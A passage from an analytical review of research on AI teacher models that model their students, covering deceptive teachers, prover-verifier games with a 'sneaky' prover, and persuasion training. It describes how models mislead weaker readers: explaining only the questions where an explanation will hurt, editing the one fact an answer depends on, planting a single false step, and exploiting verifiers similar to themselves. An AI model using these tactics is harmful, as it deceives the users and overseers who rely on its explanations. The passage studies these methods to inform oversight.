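| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

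The advice helped every new student. On the tax returns, it helped the new student more than the old one, though the test set had only 25 returns. Such advice seems to be mainly about the task. An advisor that has learned where people go wrong in the tax rules can help any model that finds those rules hard.

An explanation fitted to one student's gaps is of little use to a student without them, as the translation task shows. The task was in Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and the advisor had learned to supply knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked. GPT-5 already had most of that knowledge, so the gain shrank from 12.7 points to 1.6.

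Asawa and colleagues expect that training directly with the stronger models would work even better, but they didn't try it. *AdviSD* (2026) trains advisors for frozen commercial models in a similar way. It found that their advice transfers to other model versions and families, but doesn't replace training an advisor for the specific model.

The most informative test is in *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a teacher, Qwen3-8B, for a student's measured gain in accuracy after a conversation of up to ten turns. *Sherpa* varied the student by placing different filters in front of the same model, Qwen3-1.7B. One filter passed only messages that diagnosed the student's latest attempt, another only those that related the current subgoal to the overall plan, and a third only those that compared alternatives. If a message failed, the student never saw it, and the teacher received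 a complaint such as "Tell me the step-by-step plan." For every student, a further check blocked messages that revealed the final answer.

Xu and colleagues trained each teacher on a different kind of student, then tested every teacher on all of them. The 2023 experiment on personalized explanations lacked this comparison. The table shows how many more points each kind of student scored with these teachers than with a teacher trained on a student without preferences.

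| Teacher trained on students that want | Student with no preference | Student that wants diagnosis | Student that wants subgoals | Student that wants comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 10.0 | 13.7 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Subgoals | 15.6 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 19.7 |
| Comparisons | 1.8 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

Every teacher's gain was largest with the kind of student it trained on, by 4 to 5.5 points over its average gain with the others, which suggests some fit to that kind. But the teacher trained on subgoals did best with every kind of student, including those the other teachers had trained on. Most of what the teachers learned helped all the students, and a smaller part was specific to one kind.

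Another teacher trained on four kinds of student at once, one of them without preferences. Students averaged 69.0% accuracy with this teacher, compared with 48.6% with the untrained teacher and 36% alone. On three kinds of student not used in its training, the average rose from 47.9% to 65.1%. A teacher trained only on the student without preferences reached 48.3% on those three, almost no improvement. The variety of students mattered more than the details of the reward. A teacher trained by the method of *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, in which judges also score the tutor for helpfulness and for not leaking the solution, reached 52.7% overall, and the one trained only on the student without preferences reached 52.0%.

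This test demands less understanding of the student than it appears to, because the student states what it wants in its complaints. The teacher has to follow a request more than infer a hidden need. The final test also used the problem that the teacher had just been discussing, so it doesn't measure transfer to new problems. One of the unfamiliar kinds of student wanted to see a single step demonstrated at a time. The trained teacher satisfied this preference less often than the untrained one (21% of messages compared with 26%), yet the student's accuracy rose by 4 points. In that case the teacher seems to have become better at explaining but not at adapting to the student.

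Xu and colleagues used the filters because telling language models to prefer one style of teaching didn't make them gain more from that style than from others. Models from different families also responded to teaching in similar ways. If that is generally true, a teacher trained on one language model will also work with others, because they differ little in how they respond. People may differ more, so a teacher's success with new models is limited evidence that it will work with people.

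Training on the student's gain also didn't make the teacher better at finding the student's errors. On a separate benchmark, the teacher trained on four kinds of student located the first mistake in a solution 30.3% of the time, down from 37.1% before training. The teacher trained on subgoals, which helped its students nearly as much overall, located it 17.6% of the time. As in the wug experiment, a teacher could help students without being good at diagnosing their errors. Rewarding the student's improvement trains the teacher to do whatever raises the student's score, and a clear plan apparently helped these students more than a correct diagnosis.

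Evidence from people is so far limited to their opinions of the teaching. Xu and colleagues showed 96 high school teachers pairs of replies to a student's message. Excluding ties, the teachers preferred the trained model's reply to the untrained model's in 79.6% of judgments, though a minority thought its explanations could be overwhelming. *StudentSim* (2026) used a simulated chess student to reward a chess tutor. Competitive players rated that tutor above one without reinforcement learning and one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. Neither study tested whether people learned more from the trained model.

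## Using the same predictions to mislead the student

A teacher that can predict which explanations will help a student can also predict which will do harm. Saha and colleagues ended their 2023 study by testing whether a misleading teacher could exploit this. In separate tests, they changed which questions the teacher explained and what it wrote. Only the first change lowered the student's accuracy to chance, although the abstract makes it sound as though the teacher lied when it reports that such teachers can lower accuracy "to random chance by intentionally misleading them".

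### Ordinary explanations of the wrong questions

In the first manipulation, Flan-T5-XL wrote its usual explanations for Flan-T5-Large but sent them in reverse order, starting with the questions where expected utility was lowest. These are the questions the teacher predicts the student will get right alone and wrong after the explanation. In the second, the teacher was given examples of false explanations and imitated them. The table gives the student's accuracy on StrategyQA, in percent. Its first two rows repeat the earlier results for the same pair.

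| Teacher | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility first | 58.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Random choice | 58.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Lowest expected utility first | 58.5 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |
| Imitates false explanations | 58.5 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 62.7 |

The reversed ranking took the student from 58.5% to 53.0% at the 20% budget and to 50.8% at the 60% budget, which is about chance on yes-or-no questions. At that same 60% budget, the helpful ranking gave 71.2%. The 20-point difference comes entirely from which questions the teacher explained. (At the 100% budget there is nothing to choose, so the first three rows should agree. The half-point difference in the third is presumably variation between runs.)

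The reversed result follows almost entirely from the helpful one. With the helpful ranking, the last 200 explanations in 1,000 cost the student 69 right answers. A misleading teacher with a 20% budget sends those 200 explanations and no others. That should take the student from 585 right answers to 516, or 51.6%, and Saha and colleagues measured 53.0%. In general, if A(b) is the student's accuracy at budget b with the helpful ranking, its accuracy with the reversed ranking should be

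A(0%) + A(100%) − A(100% − b)

At the 60% budget this gives 58.5 + 63.0 − 71.3 = 50.2%, close to the 50.8% in the table.

By the same formula, a misleading teacher with perfect forecasts, a run that nobody reported, would bring Flan-T5-Large down to about 40%, which is below chance. So the student in the real experiment got some questions wrong because of an explanation and others because the teacher withheld one that would have helped, not because it was simply guessing.

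The teacher also needed the gold answers. Without them, the formula puts the student at about 59% at budgets of 20% to 80%, roughly what it scores alone. Even with them, the drop would have been much smaller for other pairs. LLaMA-65B could have lowered LLaMA-7B from 61.1% to about 58%, and on CommonsenseQA, Flan-T5-XL could have lowered Flan-T5-Large from 84.8% to about 83%. This kind of teacher misleads the student by sending explanations that were meant to help but happen to be wrong or confusing. Flan-T5-XL writes many of those on StrategyQA, and the gold answers help it find them. A more capable teacher would have fewer to send, unless it began writing false explanations on purpose.

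Such a teacher would be hard to catch by reading its explanations. Each one is an ordinary attempt to explain the question, and some may be entirely true, like the first Winehouse explanation, which still led the student to the wrong answer. An auditor would have to look at which questions the teacher chose and compare the student's answers with and without help.

### Imitating false explanations

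For the second manipulation, Saha and colleagues edited human explanations by hand, changing as little as possible, and paired them with wrong answers. One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The true explanation is that repeated bending at the waist may make back pain worse and that strawberries grow very close to the ground, so the answer is no. In the edited version, the fact about bending is unchanged, but strawberries grow high up on the tree. A reader who believes this would have no reason to expect bending and would probably answer yes.

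The edit changes the one fact that the answer depends on. A false statement about the color of strawberries would have had no effect. To mislead a student this way, a teacher has to identify which fact the answer depends on and replace it with a false one that the student will accept.

Flan-T5-XL doesn't seem to have been good at misleading the student. With its imitations of false explanations, the student scored 1 to 3 points lower than with the honest teacher's explanations at budgets of 20% to 80%, but still did better than it did alone at every budget. This may be partly because of the order in which the teacher sent the explanations. The student scored 67.0% at the 20% budget, compared with 60.4% when questions are chosen at random, which implies that this teacher was still using the helpful ranking. If it ranked questions by the predicted effect of its false explanations, the most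 misleading ones would have come last.

At the 100% budget, though, the teacher sent everything it had written, so the ranking can't explain the result. The student scored 62.7%, compared with 63.0% with the honest teacher. On average, the explanations were hardly worse than ordinary ones. Perhaps the teacher copied the style of the examples but still stated facts as accurately as it could.

Saha and colleagues' claim that more than half of the deceiving explanations turned the student's answer wrong can't be literally true. Without explanations, the student was right on 58.5% of the questions. If more than half of all the explanations had turned a right answer wrong, its final accuracy could have been at most 50%. They inferred the claim from accuracy starting to fall earlier than with the honest teacher, which shows only that the later explanations did more harm than good.

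The paper reports no run that combined the two manipulations. By the formula above, sending the imitations in reverse order would have left the student at about 51% at the 60% budget, no lower than the reversed ranking with ordinary explanations. The "random chance" result therefore comes from choosing which questions to explain, and this teacher's attempts at lying would not have lowered the student's score further.

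### A student that can't refuse

The student had no way to resist either manipulation, because it treated the teacher's explanation as its own reasoning. Its prompt didn't indicate that the text came from a teacher or that the teacher might be wrong.

The simplest defense would be for the student to answer first and ignore any explanation that leads to a different answer. This would protect it from misleading explanations, but it would also lose all the help from good ones. When Flan-T5-XL explained every question, the 230 or more answers in 1,000 that it corrected only narrowly outnumbered the 185 or more that it spoiled. On a yes-or-no question, one of two conflicting answers has to be right, so when the explanation changed the student's answer, the new answer was right at most about 55% of the time. This student would have lost little by keeping its first answers, but a student that wants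 to keep the benefit has to judge the explanations themselves.

### Training a verifier against a deceptive prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model to make that judgment. The work was done at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, and the task was grade-school mathematics. A strong model, the *prover*, writes a solution, and a weaker one, the *verifier*, estimates whether the solution is correct. In the main experiment the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round of training has two phases:

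1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture written by the provers of all the earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that do.

Both models then go back to their starting weights, and the new solutions join the verifier's training data. The sneaky prover resembles the teachers trained on their students' responses, except that it benefits from the verifier's mistakes. Its mental model of the verifier is whatever it has learned about which errors the verifier misses.

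The verifier became harder to fool. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training before its wrong solutions were as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the first round, none of them beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within their 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size stayed vulnerable to two of them until the fifth round.

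The lies that still worked became subtler. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. They need three gallons, so each pays $75. The sneaky prover gave 1150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each would pay $100. Everything after the division follows correctly. Like the strawberry edit, this is a single false step at an important point, but here the model found it by itself.

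Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. Training the prover only to get right answers had made its solutions harder for people to judge. When training included the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. These results, from 75 participants and almost 16,000 judgments, are decent evidence that text a small model can check is also easier for a person to check.

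The evidence about deception is much weaker. People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, and the abstract reports this without qualification. But the result comes from an earlier pilot with 10 people, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have made the later solutions easier to judge, but fatigue could explain the fall.

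In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. They suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, although they can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused this. If they are right, a deceptive model is most dangerous to readers whose errors it can predict well, which would include copies of itself.

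The method needs gold answers for training, and the helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, removed this loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's job. A *solver* finds the answer, and a *translator* rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. On similar problems, the solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% after translation, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained with roughly the 2024 method. A sneaky translator again needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

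Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the protocol Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations. One obvious restriction is that the verifier can't ask questions and can only accept or reject a finished solution.

### A verifier that can ask questions

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc et al., 2026) introduces *prover-verifier deliberation*, in which the verifier can challenge the weakest part of an argument before it decides. Neither model receives special training. The method fails, for example, when the verifier asks questions but accepts any confident-sounding reply, showing the same credulity as the 2023 student.

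In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) tested the method with a deceptive prover. They gave the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correct answers to the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. The verifier, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't know about this instruction and could question the prover for up to 12 rounds. It accepted the wrong answer on 12 questions, or 6.1%.

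In a second version, the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense. The verifier then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1%, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). This is about the simplest mental model of the verifier a prover could have, so the result is weak evidence about what a detailed one would add.

A verifier can achieve a low false-acceptance rate by rejecting nearly everything, so the figures should be compared with those for honest provers. When the same prover was trying to answer the questions, Haiku accepted 101 of its 151 correct first answers without a change (67%) and 7 of its 47 incorrect ones (15%). Haiku was therefore fairly discriminating, but it also rejected many correct answers.

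The verifier was also fooled more often by honest mistakes (15%) than by deliberate lies (6% to 9%). Seven cases are too few to conclude much from, and the prover's honest mistakes tend to fall on harder questions, where a verifier is also more likely to go wrong. Still, the difference matches the 2023 result, in which the teacher did more damage by sending its ordinary mistakes than by trying to write false explanations. A prover probably reaches its honest mistakes through plausible reasoning, which it has to invent when told to defend a wrong answer.

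On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of much harder questions, Haiku's judgment did not help. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's incorrect first answers and 25% of its correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and so challenge only the parts it partly understands. A stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better with GPT-5.5 as the prover, accepting 74% of the correct answers and 37% of the incorrect ones. Being able to ask questions protects a student only if it can tell good replies from bad ones. Neither prover was trying to deceive, so these figures measure how well a verifier can check arguments at the edge of its knowledge.

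### Accurate predictions or a credulous student

One reading of these experiments is that an accurate mental model of the student is as useful for harm as it is for help. When the teacher is choosing which questions to explain, this follows from arithmetic. Suppose accuracy changes linearly from A(0%) to A(100%) as more randomly chosen questions are explained. By the formula above, the reversed ranking falls as far below that line at one budget as the helpful ranking rises above it at the complementary budget (20% and 80%, for instance). Any improvement in the teacher's forecasts therefore increases both the gain and the loss. This is a concern for proposals such as agentic interpretability, in which a model builds a mental model of the person it is informing.

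Han, Liu and You (2025) provide evidence from outside teaching in *ToMAP*. They trained small language models to argue for one side of a controversial question and rewarded them for shifting another model's stated opinion. In the ToMAP version, the persuader also lists likely objections to its claim, and a separate predictor estimates from the conversation how much the listener agrees with each one. The table shows the average shift in the listener's agreement, in percentage points, after each side has spoken three times.

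| Listener | Qwen persuader, ordinary training | Qwen persuader, ToMAP | Llama persuader, ordinary training | Llama persuader, ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 14.7 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 11.3 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Phi-4 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The additions helped both persuaders by almost 5 points with the listener they had trained on. With new listeners, the results ranged from a gain of 5.8 points to a loss of 1.6. The gain of 5.8 is less impressive because the Qwen persuader had scored 21.5 with Phi-4 before any training. The claims were matters of opinion, so the persuaders weren't necessarily deceiving anyone, but the method doesn't require a claim to be true. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the list of likely objections, which would help even a persuader that knew nothing about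 its listener.

Alternatively, the experiments may mostly measure how credulous the student is. The 2023 student had to adopt whatever text it received, and the reversed ranking worked well only for a teacher that made many mistakes and had the gold answers to identify them. Deception became harder when the reader could reject an explanation, especially when it had trained to do so. Knowing a little about the verifier made no clear difference to Sonnet's success. In the persuasion experiments by Moore and colleagues, o3 shifted people's opinions without needing to work out what they believed.

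I find the second reading of the 2023 result more convincing, because help and harm are symmetric only if the student accepts every explanation. A student that could recognize the bad ones would keep most of the help and avoid most of the harm, however well the teacher predicted its answers. But the first reading becomes convincing again when the student can't check the explanations, as with Haiku on Humanity's Last Exam, and those are also the questions where a student most needs a teacher.

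A direct test would have two deceptive provers try to fool a verifier that can reject their arguments, with only one prover given a record of the verifier's past judgments. If the prover with the record fooled the verifier more often, and still did after the verifier had trained on that prover's lies, the danger would come from the teacher's predictions as well as from the student's trust.
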